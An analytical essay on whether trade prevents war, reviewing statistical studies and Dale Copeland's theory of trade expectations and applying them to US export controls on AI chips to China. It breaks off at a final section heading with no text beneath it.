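# Trade, war and AI chips: the commercial peace and Copeland's theory of trade expectations

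## The claim that trade prevents war, and the statistical evidence

The commercial peace is the claim that trade, or open markets more broadly, makes war between states less likely. It bears on a current dispute over whether US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China make war more or less likely. One company, TSMC, makes most of these chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its own, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

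Montesquieu held in the eighteenth century that trade naturally leads nations to peace, Kant agreed in 1795, and Norman Angell argued shortly before the First World War that economic ties had made war between great powers too costly. In the study of international relations, the claim that trade prevents war belongs to liberalism, a family of theories in which commerce, democratic government and international institutions can restrain states from fighting. Its main rival is realism, in which states without a common authority put security and relative power first.

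### Why trade might keep the peace

Two states are economically interdependent when each would lose by breaking off their trade and investment. According to the best-known liberal argument, a state that attacks its trading partner gives up the gains from their trade. These forgone gains are the opportunity cost of war, and the larger they are, the more a government should concede to avoid fighting.

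Thoenig (2024), in *Trade policy in the shadow of war*, questions whether lost trade matters much compared with the casualties and destruction of a war. He knows of only one attempt to measure this, by the economists Glick and Taylor. They estimated that the Second World War cost the belligerents 6.6% of permanent GDP on average, and that forgone trade cost them another 2.5%. On those figures, lost trade increased the cost of the war by more than a third.

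An extra cost of that size can matter because of how wars begin in the bargaining models that economists use. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2007), in *Make Trade not War?*, assume that two states always do better in total by settling a dispute than by fighting over it. But each knows things about its own army and its own endurance that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength in order to win a bigger concession. Sometimes both exaggerate too much and the talks fail. The chance that a dispute escalates comes out as

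P = 1 − (Peace − War)² / (4 × V² × w₁ × w₂)

Here Peace is the two states' combined welfare if they settle, and War is their combined expected welfare if they fight. The terms w₁ and w₂ are each state's expected welfare in a war, and V measures how much private information the two sides hold. Because fighting would disrupt trade between the two states, more trade widens the gap between Peace and War and lowers P. More private information raises P. Trade doesn't resolve the dispute, but it makes both governments less willing to risk bluffing.

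That argument treats each state as a single calculating actor. A second argument concerns groups within the state. Exporters with customers across the border, manufacturers who need foreign parts and investors with factories abroad would all lose from a war, and they can lobby against it. Their lobbying could restrain even a leader who cares little about national income, provided they can influence the government. Industries that compete with imports may push in the opposite direction.

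A third mechanism is that trade can reveal how willing a leader is to fight. When the leader of an open economy threatens another country, investors sell and traders hold back, so the threat hurts the leader's own country. A leader who was bluffing would be less willing to accept that harm. The opponent therefore learns something about the leader's resolve without a battle, and the two can settle on terms that reflect it. Political scientists call this costly signalling.

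The last mechanism is the falling value of conquest. A conqueror can take over farmland or a mine more or less intact. Skills, mobile capital and places in a global supply chain are harder to seize, and Stephen Brooks argued in 2005 that it had become pointless to conquer economies built on them for economic gain. The political scientist Patrick McDonald, whose list of mechanisms appears in the Montreal Economic Institute's *Make Trade Not War*, argues that commerce is more efficient than conquest. Peter Liberman, however, has argued that occupiers in the twentieth century did profit from industrial economies they had overrun.

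### Dependence as vulnerability

Realists think the same ties make states vulnerable. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a state can use trade to coerce a partner that needs it more, and Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin added that this vulnerability can lead to conflict. Realists also worry about unequal gains, because a rival that gains more from trade can spend the difference on arms.

Recent cases of coercion are easy to find. Demir (2023), in *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, describes one from the chip industry. South Korea buys close to 90% of its photoresist, a chemical needed to make integrated circuits, from Japan. In 2019, after a South Korean ruling on restitution for the Second World War, Japan put photoresist and two other chip materials under export licences, and Korean firms had no other supplier to turn to. Nobody went to war over photoresist,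 of course. The realist point is that a state in South Korea's position has reason to resent its dependence and to try to end it, and that some states may try to end it by force. (Dale Copeland's theory, on which the effect of dependence turns on whether leaders expect trade to continue, tries to do justice to both camps.)

The standard counterexample to the liberal view is the First World War, which broke out after decades of growth in world trade. Liberals have two replies. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu, in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), argue that the states which set off the war, chiefly Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, were not very interdependent. McDonald and Kevin Sweeney argue that trade had grown before the war because of cheaper transport rather than freer trade policy, which makes the period a poor test of a theory about open markets. Both replies have some force, but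 Britain and Germany went to war even though they had a great deal of trade with each other to lose.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a newer counterexample, as is the conflict between them in 2014. The two countries had strong trade ties before 2014, and the conflict that year weakened them. Between 2012 and 2016, according to figures that Thoenig takes from Korovkin and Makarin, Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from 25.7% to 9.9%, and its share of Ukraine's imports from 32.4% to 13.1%. Liberals can therefore answer that trade ties were already much weaker by the 2022 invasion, but this doesn't explain why strong ties failed to prevent the conflict of 2014.

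Liberals can also fairly point out that they claim trade makes war less likely, not impossible. A single war or a single case of peace therefore cannot settle whether they are right.

### What the counts show

Worldwide totals of trade and conflict reveal little about whether trade prevents war. In the long-run series Thoenig compares, trade and conflict were both high in the late nineteenth century and both declined between the world wars. After 1945 trade rose while conflict fell, and after 1990 trade rose steeply with no clear further fall in conflict. Researchers therefore compare pairs of states, year by year.

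Wars are too rare for much statistical analysis, so studies usually measure militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. This category is broad, and a result about disputes may not hold for wars. For example, Peru several times sent its navy to seize American fishing boats in waters it claimed, and the Correlates of War project, which supplies the standard data, codes this as a use of force, four on a five-point scale.

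Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, supply the figures that liberals cite most. They followed nearly 10,000 pairs of states from 1885 to 1992 and measured each pair's mutual trade as a share of GDP, using the figure for the state that depended on it less, since that state is freer to use force. They controlled for democracy, alliances, relative power, distance, shared membership of international organisations and the pair's past disputes. For two neighbouring minor powers with little mutual trade, they estimate a 0.86% chance each year of a dispute in which at least one soldier dies. If trade rises to about 1.25% of GDP, a level that only a tenth of neighbouring pairs exceed, the chance falls by 32%, to 0.58%. The chance of a dispute of any kind falls by 20%. Democracy has a much stronger effect in their model, where raising the less democratic state's democracy score by a comparable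 amount cuts fatal disputes by 86%.

Barbieri (1996) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Economic Interdependence*. Her sample covers 1870 to 1938, with 14,341 pair-years, 270 militarized disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate interdependence went with fewer disputes, but extensive interdependence went with more, whether or not the dependence was mutual. She found no effect on wars, though a real effect would be hard to detect with only 14 of them. Her result may differ from Oneal and Russett's partly because she measured a partner's share of a country's total trade rather than trade relative to GDP. Martin and colleagues point to a more serious problem, which is that she did not control for distance. Countries close together trade more and also fight more, so leaving out distance tends to make trade look dangerous. Barbieri did control for shared borders, which removes some of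 this bias but probably not all.

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argued that economic development, free markets (especially the free movement of capital across borders) and similar foreign-policy interests explain the peace that others had credited to democracy. His earlier work with Quan Li and Charles Boehmer had linked capital ties to peace independently of trade. This fits the signalling mechanism, because in a crisis money can leave a country faster than goods can. It also means that a country might trade a great deal and still lack this restraint on war if its government stops capital from leaving.

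The result that is hardest to reconcile with the simple liberal view comes from economists who accept its premises. In the bargaining model above, a state is restrained by its dependence on the country it might fight. Trade with other countries weakens that restraint by making the loss of any one partner less damaging. Martin and colleagues tested this on the years 1950 to 2000. Their preferred sample contained 223,788 pair-years and 1,223 conflicts, defined as a display of force or worse. Trade between two states lowered the chance of conflict between them, while openness to the rest of the world raised it. Because globalisation increased both, they also calculated the net effect. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the growth of trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the yearly chance of conflict from 3.67% to 4.46%, an increase of about a fifth. For distant pairs, the effect was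 very small.

The finding that openness to the wider world makes war more likely survives nearly every check. The evidence that trade within a pair promotes peace is weaker. That effect is only weakly significant in their main estimate, and it vanishes when they compare each pair with itself over time, which they plausibly attribute to poor trade data on countries in conflict. It returns when they use outside sources of variation in trade, such as European tariff preferences for poor countries. Lee and Pyun, using 243,225 observations from the same half-century, also found that trade within a pair promotes peace, but they found that global openness does too, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019).

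Two later studies suggest that the effect of trade depends on the pair of countries. Ito's *Trade and War, Revisited* (2025) finds a link between trade and peace among pairs of democracies, but a weak or almost absent one where one of the two countries is authoritarian. If that is right, the averages above overstate the case that trade helps keep the peace between the United States and China. Tzavellas and Wei's *Trade and War* (2024) traces supply chains from 1965 to 2014, counting indirect dependence through third countries as well as direct trade. A one-standard-error rise in the lopsidedness of a pair's dependence was associated with 22% lower odds of conflict, whereas realists would expect lopsided dependence to be more dangerous. In their model, lopsidedness helps because the weaker side has fewer good alternatives to a settlement and the stronger side knows it, which leaves less room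 for bluffing.

### Whether peace causes trade

All of these correlations could also arise because peace produces trade. Merchants avoid places where they expect fighting, and insurers charge more to cover shipments there. Governments steer trade towards friends and keep strategic goods from enemies. Trade and peace would then be correlated even if trade did nothing to prevent war.

Conflict does reduce some trade. In Oneal and Russett's data, a fatal dispute cuts trade between the two countries by more than 33% in the following year and by nearly 26% in the year after. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, find that both armed conflict and hostility over trade policy reduce trade, while routine diplomatic friction has no effect. They estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between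 the United States and China.

Oneal and Russett used timing to separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade. They found that a pair of countries' trade over the previous seven years helps predict a dispute between them, even after accounting for their disputes over those years. But timing is an imperfect guide to cause, since traders may see trouble coming and leave early.

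In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated two equations together, one for the effect of trade on conflict and one for the effect of conflict on trade. They found that conflict reduced trade but that trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 with a reanalysis. They argued that the size of two countries and the distance between them affect fighting as well as commerce, so both equations should include them. With that change, trade again appeared to reduce conflict. They also argued that if disputes damage trade, leaders who ignore the damage are behaving irrationally. In another 2010 article, Keshk and his co-authors still found that the pacifying effect of trade was fragile and that the effect of conflict on trade was robust. Because the result depends so much on which controls go into which equation, more equations of the same kind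 are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

A better test needs a change in trade that is unrelated to relations between the two governments. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the growth of aviation. From the 1960s onwards, long-range jets and dedicated freighters made air transport much cheaper, which helped some pairs of countries far more than others. Goods going by sea from Lithuania to Iraq travel 14,000 kilometres, while the direct air route is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air transport made little difference to their trade. If conflict declined more among pairs like Lithuania and Iraq, and nothing else about air routes explains the decline, then trade was the cause. Using data from 1962 to 2014, the paper reports that trade reduced both the probability and the intensity of conflict.

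Doubling trade between two countries is said to cut their chance of militarized conflict by about 30%. The paper's abstract gives no number. The figure comes from *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which Christopher Meissner, one of the paper's four authors, wrote with Philip Luck for CSIS. They add that evidence from the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia, gives the same answer. About 0.55% of the pair-years in Martin and colleagues' sample had a conflict, so a 30% cut would bring the rate below 0.4%.

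This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations, but it assumes that cheaper flight affects conflict only through trade, and aircraft also carry tourists, migrants and soldiers. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025), however, uses a similar contrast between sea and air distances and detects no effect of trade on how closely two governments align politically. The two results are compatible if trade makes fighting expensive without making governments friendlier. The second is harder to reconcile with Luck and Meissner's further statement that trade reduces strategic rivalry, meaning the extent to which governments see each other as threatening enemies.

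Older history offers some support. Ahsan, Panza and Song, in *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, use shifts in Atlantic winds and cyclones as an outside source of variation in trade. They conclude that the growth of Atlantic trade between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries lowered the likelihood of a conflict starting within Europe by about 14%, from a base of 2.3%. They identify two channels. One was fear of losing that trade, and the other was higher wages and smaller armies.

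### Trade that continues during war

Nearly all of this, including the formula, assumes that war interrupts trade. Grinberg disputes that in *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* (2026). She writes that in most great-power wars since the Crimean War, the belligerents chose to keep trading with each other. Russia sold Britain industrial raw materials while they fought in Crimea. India exported steel, iron and coal to Pakistan during their 1965 war. Russian gas crossed Ukraine by pipeline for nearly three years after the 2022 invasion.

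Her explanation is that governments sort goods by how soon they could help the enemy. Weapons and food help immediately, while raw cotton takes longer because industry must process it first. If a government expects the war to end before the enemy can turn its gains from trade into military strength, it can keep selling. Britain expected a short war in 1914 and at first let its firms export cotton, jute and steel to Germany. A government may also continue a trade if losing it would do lasting damage at home. In the middle of the First World War, Britain periodically licensed imports of German hosiery needles because its textile industry could not do without them. Governments end these exceptions as a war grows longer or threatens the state's survival.

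Estimates of how much trade falls during war weaken the opportunity-cost argument but don't refute it. Glick and Taylor, whose data run from 1870 to 1997 and include both world wars, find that trade between enemies falls by 85% during a conflict. Martin and colleagues, who start in 1950 and count much smaller clashes, put the fall at about 38%, and some earlier studies found no significant drop. A government planning a long, high-stakes war should still expect to lose most of its trade with the enemy, but trade is a weaker deterrent to a government that expects a quick, limited war, because it has less to lose.

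## Copeland's theory of trade expectations and its historical test

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argued in a 1996 article and a 2015 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*, that leaders' expectations about future trade determine whether dependence on trade restrains a state or provokes it. A dependent state whose leaders expect trade to continue has good reason to stay moderate. If they expect other countries to cut off that trade, they may prefer to fight.

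### How the theory works

Copeland starts from the realist assumption that great-power leaders care only about their state's long-term security. Higher incomes or re-election matter to them only as means to that end. Trade affects security because military strength rests on economic strength. In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) argues that this is why Japan after the Meiji Restoration and China after Mao's death abandoned self-sufficiency and joined the world economy. Both gained cheap raw materials and profitable markets but became vulnerable to embargoes.

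To measure how much a state depends on trade, Copeland uses an example with two states, X and Y, which he repeats in his reply to three reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). On its own, Y has an output of 100. Trade with X lets Y specialise and raises its output to 110. If X then cuts Y off, output falls to 85 rather than 100, because Y has built its economy around foreign customers and materials. Copeland calls the drop of 15 below the pre-trade level the costs of adjustment.

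Liberals count Y's gain of 10 and realists worry about its loss of 15. Copeland adds the two, so Y's dependence is 25. X gains only 7 from the trade and would fall to 95 without it, so its dependence is 12. Because Y has more at stake, Copeland expects Y's behaviour to determine how likely war is.

The last step is to ask what Y's leaders expect. Here is an illustration built on Copeland's numbers. Suppose they think that trade will continue with probability p. Y's expected output if it trades is then

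110p + 85(1 − p) = 85 + 25p

If Y has not yet opened its economy, it can stay closed and keep its 100, so trade is worth the risk only when p is above 0.6. Once Y has specialised, it can't simply go back to 100. Suppose a war to seize the resources and markets it needs would leave it with 95 on average, allowing for destruction and the chance of defeat. War then looks better than waiting when p falls below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, Y's leaders would regret having opened the economy but would still keep the peace.

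Both larger gains from trade and larger costs of adjustment increase Y's dependence, but the gains make Y less inclined to fight and the costs make it more inclined. If trade raised Y's output to 120 instead of 110, its dependence would be 35, and war would look attractive only when p fell below about 0.29. If trade still gave 110 but a cut-off left Y with 75, its dependence would also be 35, but war would look attractive whenever p fell below about 0.57.

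The current volume of trade is therefore a poor guide to the risk of war. Germany traded heavily between 1900 and 1914, but Copeland explains the First World War by arguing that German leaders had reason to think other powers were about to cut off their country's trade or had already begun to. Between 1972 and 1974, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little but hoped to trade more, and their relations improved.

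### The trade-security spiral

A state that fears losing its access to trade can try to protect that access by building a navy or taking control of its suppliers. Its trading partners may see this as aggression and restrict trade, which makes the state even more afraid. Copeland calls this cycle a trade-security spiral. Promises alone can't end it, because neither side can bind its future governments. But both sides can see the danger, so the dependent state has a reason to behave moderately and its partner has a reason to build a reputation for reliability.

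*On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno 2017) lists six developments that, in Copeland's theory, can make one state, X, a less reliable trade partner for another, Y. Y's relations with other great powers may change. Unrest may break out in a small state that both X and Y need, or another great power may move against a third country, and either event can lead X to intervene. X may come to fear Y's growth, or run short of raw materials and look for them abroad. X's legislature may also reject its government's trade policy. Copeland thinks this damaged US relations with the Soviet Union in 1972–74, when fights in Congress convinced Soviet leaders that the promised trade would not come.

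In Copeland's example, X fears Y's growth but still trades with it, even though Y gains more from the trade and this helps a rival catch up. Copeland's explanation is that X gets leverage over Y in return. Richard Maass, one of the three reviewers, doesn't think this is a good bargain. He argues that X would eventually have to use its leverage to recover what it has lost, and by then Y would be stronger and better able to resist.

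Copeland replies that refusing to trade has drawbacks too. Trade can secure Y's cooperation and keep it from starting a war, as he believes US trade with China did from 1985 to 2010. Y's growth doesn't come only from trade, and domestic problems may stop it from ever overtaking X. In a world of several great powers, a state that refuses to trade may also fall behind the others. These arguments explain well enough why X would begin trading with Y, but not how long X should continue. Copeland says that depends on circumstances, which is sensible but gives X's leaders little guidance.

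Erik Gartzke, whose work on capital ties appeared in the previous section, makes a similar point. *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War* (Gartzke 2017) argues that if both governments correctly foresee that trade will strengthen one relative to the other, the prospect of trade won't reassure the one that falls behind and may worry it.

### Japan from 1930 to 1941

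Japan is Copeland's most detailed case. From 1880 to 1930, he argues, its leaders expected to keep their access to foreign markets and so let the country become dependent on them. In 1930 the United States imposed the Smoot-Hawley tariff, and over the next decade the United States, Britain and France retreated into more closed trading areas. Japan responded by seeking more control over its commerce with its neighbours, above all with Manchuria, which its leaders had long considered essential to Japan's future as a great power. These moves made Japan look more aggressive and gave Britain and the United States new reasons to restrict its imports of raw materials, including oil.

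In 1941 the United States stopped selling Japan oil. Copeland counts three rounds of Japanese diplomacy that year to get the sanctions relaxed. Japan moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way, even though Japan's leaders thought their chances of winning were low. They thought Japan might eventually recover from the loss of oil, but that the United States and the Soviet Union, which had plenty of their own, would keep growing in the meantime and overtake it militarily in the region. Copeland therefore considers the war preventive, begun because Japan expected to be weaker later.

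Copeland also argues, in a claim he calls controversial, that Roosevelt kept the oil embargo in place to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, knowing that it would push Japan south and into war with the United States. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and a Japanese attack from the east would have forced Soviet troops to fight on two fronts. Copeland argues that Japan would have used any deal that restored its oil to launch that attack, and that the talks failed because Japan would not promise not to.

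If Copeland is right about Roosevelt, the case is less useful as evidence for his theory. Patrick Shea, another reviewer, points out that on this account Japan would have gone to war with or without a deal. Copeland agrees that Japan was determined to attack either north or south, and replies that he wants to explain why it attacked the United States in particular. That is a reasonable question for a historian, but the theory links good expectations to moderate behaviour, and here restoring trade would only have changed Japan's target. Copeland could argue that a decade of closing markets had already damaged Japan's confidence by 1941, and that one oil deal could not have restored it.

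That would make the case depend more on the contrast between the years before and after 1930, which isn't clear-cut. Japan fought China in 1894–95, when its trade expectations were supposedly good, and Copeland himself explains that war mainly by economic realism, his name for the view that dependence makes states insecure and so pushes them to seize resources and markets. He also explains the war between Japan and China that began in 1937 by liberal arguments, which in his scheme include domestic causes of war.

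### The survey of forty cases

Copeland's broader test covers 40 periods of crisis, war or easing rivalry among the great powers between 1790 and 1991. For the cases that involved trade, he searched historical documents for evidence of what leaders expected and why they acted. He judged that economic interdependence mattered in 30 of the 40, and then asked which theories at least partly explained what the leaders did.

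| Theory | Share of all 40 cases | Share of the 30 in which interdependence mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Trade expectations | 65% | 87% |
| Economic realism | 28% | 37% |
| Liberalism (opportunity cost) | 7% | 10% |

The percentages correspond to about 26, 11 and 3 cases. The last column adds up to more than 100% because Copeland credited some cases to more than one theory. Some of his choices worked against his own theory. He counted the Napoleonic Wars, which fit it well, as a single case, and he included the French and Austrian interventions of 1821–23 and the Belgian crisis of 1830, which don't support it.

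Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the reviewers, complains that Copeland dismisses some cases in a few sentences and gives no firm rules for awarding credit. Copeland replies that the short cases are mostly the ten that had little to do with trade, where he accepted what most historians believe. That explains the uneven coverage, but the worry remains that the scores rest on the judgement of one scholar, whose own theory scored best.

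A more serious objection is that the survey leaves out great powers that stayed at peace. Fordham's example is Britain and the United States, which had little conflict after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, perhaps partly because they traded so much. Morelli and Sonno explain that this omission is especially unfair to liberalism, because if trade prevents wars, its successes are crises that never happened, and a list of crises can't include them. Gartzke adds that trade may stop countries from becoming rivals.

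Copeland defends the survey by saying that he also studied the years before each crisis, to see whether the risk of war rose as expectations worsened, and that he included the ends of rivalries as well as their beginnings. This makes the survey better evidence about how expectations shape crises, but the comparison with liberalism is still unfair. The 7% in the table doesn't measure how often trade keeps the peace.

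### Other criticisms and Copeland's replies

Fordham also argues that trade expectations theory is the liberal opportunity-cost argument under another name. What a state would lose by fighting always lies in the future, and researchers use current trade to measure it only because they have no better measure. Gartzke agrees, and they are right on this point, so Copeland's emphasis on the future is less novel than he suggests.

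His reply about the costs of adjustment is better. The usual liberal argument is that a state that expects its trade to end loses a reason to keep the peace. Copeland argues that it also gains a reason to fight, because in the example above waiting would leave it with 85, which is worse than if it had never traded. This is a real difference between the theories, whichever tradition one assigns them to.

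Copeland's treatment of domestic politics is harder to defend. He writes that domestic forces were "hardly ever" the main reason states went to war, and bases this largely on what leaders said in their deliberations. Fordham answers that domestic politics also determines which leaders take part in those deliberations. In Japan, assassinations and other pressures had helped produce a group of leaders so committed to great-power status that they would risk a war they expected to lose.

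Copeland replies that he tested domestic explanations in every controversial case and found that domestic factors often played a supporting role. In the records of Japanese conferences from June 1940 to November 1941, he finds that opinions varied and that those who wanted a deal prevailed through all three rounds of talks. He therefore rejects the common view that militarists had hijacked the state. This is a good answer to the charge that he ignored domestic politics, but it only partly answers Fordham's point about selection, since a group can disagree about a deal with Washington and still agree that Japan must dominate Manchuria.

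Maass has a different complaint, that the theory concerns two states trading with each other, while most of the cases concern great powers competing over other places, such as Manchuria, Turkey or Africa. Copeland points out that third parties are among the developments that can start a spiral, but they play only a minor part in his example. His 2024 book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, extends the theory to all US foreign policy since the Revolution. According to City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy*, the book argues that great powers have an incentive to expand their economic spheres before rivals can shut them out.

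Shea's main objection is that the theory has no time horizon. A state that loses its trade can gradually rebuild the industries it gave up, so Y's output should climb from 85 back to 100, and it is unclear why its leaders would risk a war over a temporary loss. Copeland answers that great powers care about their position relative to others. If Y needs five years to get back to 100, and its rivals have meanwhile reached 115, 120 and 130, Y has become much less secure. This answer is convincing for a state with dangerous rivals, but it doesn't establish how far ahead leaders actually look. Copeland assumes that they value the future as much as the present. He relaxes this assumption when a case seems to require it, which makes the theory more realistic but also harder to prove wrong.

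Shea also asks why Japan attacked only after the oil had stopped. If expectations drive states to war, Japan should have struck earlier. Copeland replies that nobody before 1929 foresaw the collapse of world trade, and that great powers usually try diplomacy before they fight. Even after the embargo began, Japan's leaders had to judge whether it would last, and they chose war when they concluded it would. This reply succeeds, but it also means that the case of Japan in 1941 can't show whether expectations matter more than actual trade, because by then both were bad. Germany before 1914 is a better test, because its trade was still high when, in Copeland's view, its expectations had turned negative.

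Copeland admits that the lack of a direct measure of expectations is a problem. Most of the leaders he studies are dead, and those in office would be unlikely to answer a survey about their fears. He uses documents instead, and treats statistics such as tariff levels as rough indications of what leaders probably expected. Morelli and Sonno accept that no direct measure exists but think researchers could find numbers for at least three of the six developments that can start a spiral: relations with other powers, fear of a partner's growth and the depletion of raw materials.

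They started with neighbouring countries. They measured dependence as the trade between two countries as a share of their combined total imports, and found that higher dependence was associated with less conflict. Conflict was more likely when only one of the two had oil and the oil lay near the border. They then compared pairs whose exports relied on foreign inputs to a similar degree with pairs whose reliance was very unequal. In the more equal pairs, dependence on each other's trade was associated with less conflict, and oil made no clear difference. In the unequal pairs, trade dependence made no clear difference, but one-sided oil near the border was associated with an annual chance of armed conflict about 27 percentage points higher.

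These results, which Morelli and Sonno call preliminary, fit Copeland's view that vulnerability can cancel out the peaceful effects of trade. They do not directly test expectations, because oil near a border gives the neighbour something to seize whatever its leaders think about future trade.

Gartzke's remaining question is where leaders' expectations come from, and better data would not answer it. If war depends on what leaders believe about future trade, two governments could fight over a mistaken forecast even when both would have gained from continued commerce. The six developments help explain why expectations change, but not why one government would see a new tariff as a temporary dispute and another would see it as the start of a blockade.

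## The argument that cutting China off from AI chips raises the risk of war

How Copeland's theory applies to China and AI chips depends on what Chinese leaders expect about future trade, and the best available evidence of that is what they have seen the United States do.

### The record since 2022

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a license for it. In 2020 the United States barred the Chinese firm Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first broad US controls, which restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. The agency extended these rules in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony,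 Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), the new version blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. In December 2024 the agency added controls on chips and equipment with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

In 2025 the Trump administration began to loosen some of the restrictions. In July it let US companies sell chip-design software to China again (Pham and Scholten, *The Chain of Peace*, 2026). In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that had extended its controls to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies.

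The largest concession came in January 2026 and concerned Nvidia's H200, an AI chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. Until then the agency had presumed it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case. One condition is that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive. By the time of the Trump–Xi summit in May, Washington had cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance.

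The US tightened its policy again in November 2026, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia that US authorities suspect of helping China obtain restricted chips. A rule published on 19 November stops Chinese companies from renting large quantities of AI chips in overseas data centers if they are not allowed to buy those chips. According to McGuire, the rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and restores a barrier to Chinese shell companies having AI chips made at TSMC or Samsung.

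Congress is close to going further. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips they ship abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines and give the allies 150 days to align their rules. McGuire expects all three to pass by the end of the year. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence.

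### What Chinese leaders might conclude

Copeland discussed erratic trade policy in an interview for Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025). He placed expectations on a scale from complete confidence that trade will continue to complete certainty that it will stop. His example was Brazil, which President Trump had just threatened with 50% tariffs. He suggested that Brazil's leaders might have been 70% confident of a deal before the threat and should now put the odds at 50%, since Trump often retreats. He said a government in that position should hedge by finding other trading partners and wait to see what happens.

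If China's leaders see chip policy the same way, the reversals are less alarming than a steady tightening would be. In the previous section's illustration using Copeland's numbers, fifty-fifty odds were bad enough for a dependent state to regret opening its economy, but not bad enough for it to go to war. There are also signs of hedging. In November, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described Chinese AI companies trying to rent Nvidia-powered computers abroad because they feared new restrictions. The rule of 19 November then restricted such rentals.

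But even odds may be too high. Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 but never on Blackwell, so Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that no president will let them have the best American chips. A law is also harder to reverse than an agency's rule. Copeland thinks a partner's expectations can worsen when a legislature rejects its own government's trade policy, and the three bills come close to that. Beijing had already denounced the bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but public protest is only weak evidence of what its leaders privately expect.

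The tariff dispute of 2025 gives more reason for hope. The United States raised tariffs on China to 145%, China threatened to withhold rare earths, and by 12 May the two had agreed to a truce. Copeland took this as a sign that officials in Washington learn quickly. Beijing may have learned that it can win back access by bargaining, which on his theory is a strong reason not to go to war for it.

### Copeland's own position

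People who warn that chip controls could provoke a war often compare them with the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack in 1941. Copeland made that comparison in August 2022, six weeks before the first broad controls. He wrote that China relied on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-tech chips and needed them to catch up with the United States, much as Japan had needed foreign oil to maintain its position. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington would cut off those chips, he argued, they might decide to take Taiwan before China's economy declined. He mentioned a prominent Chinese economist who had said in June 2022 that China should seize Taiwan's chip factories if it faced sanctions like those on Russia.

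He advised assuring Beijing that it would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, though not the sophisticated Dutch machines needed to make them. He expected Xi Jinping to dislike this, since China would still depend on outsiders. But he thought China would have every reason to be moderate, because an attack would bring sanctions and might accidentally wreck Taiwan's chip factories.

The United States instead restricted advanced chips and machines together. More than four years later, China has not attacked Taiwan. This is only limited evidence against the comparison with 1941, because the controls have never amounted to an embargo. They did not cover the older, simpler chips that make up most of the market, and some advanced chips later went back on sale to China.

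By July 2025 Copeland was more relaxed about controls. Asked whether they had pushed China to develop its own technology, he said that China had been trying to anyway, and that controls had sped up the effort a little but had still slowed China's progress. By his figures, China still bought 70–75% of its semiconductors abroad, or at least of its high-tech ones. He favoured continued restrictions on the most advanced technology, though he recognised that there were ways around them.

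He opposed full decoupling, a general break in trade between the two economies, and cited a Bloomberg estimate that it could shrink China's economy by 15–17%. He was willing to bet $100 that Trump would not attempt it. He also thought a Chinese attack on Taiwan very unlikely, because China's exports and imports together equaled 38% of its GDP and its leaders needed that trade to keep the country stable.

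Copeland is therefore a supporter of some chip controls, even though opponents can draw on his theory and his comparison with oil. His two statements are consistent if China's expectations about trade in general matter more than its access to any one product. But in the same interview he stressed that particular products can matter enormously. Petrol, he said, is a tiny part of a car's weight, but the car won't move without it. He was talking about rare earths, but the same could be true of advanced chips if AI becomes as important as both governments seem to believe. In that case, continued trade in everything else would not reassure Beijing much. Copeland does not say how far restrictions can go before they affect China the way the oil embargo affected Japan.

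### Thompson's proposal to keep China buying

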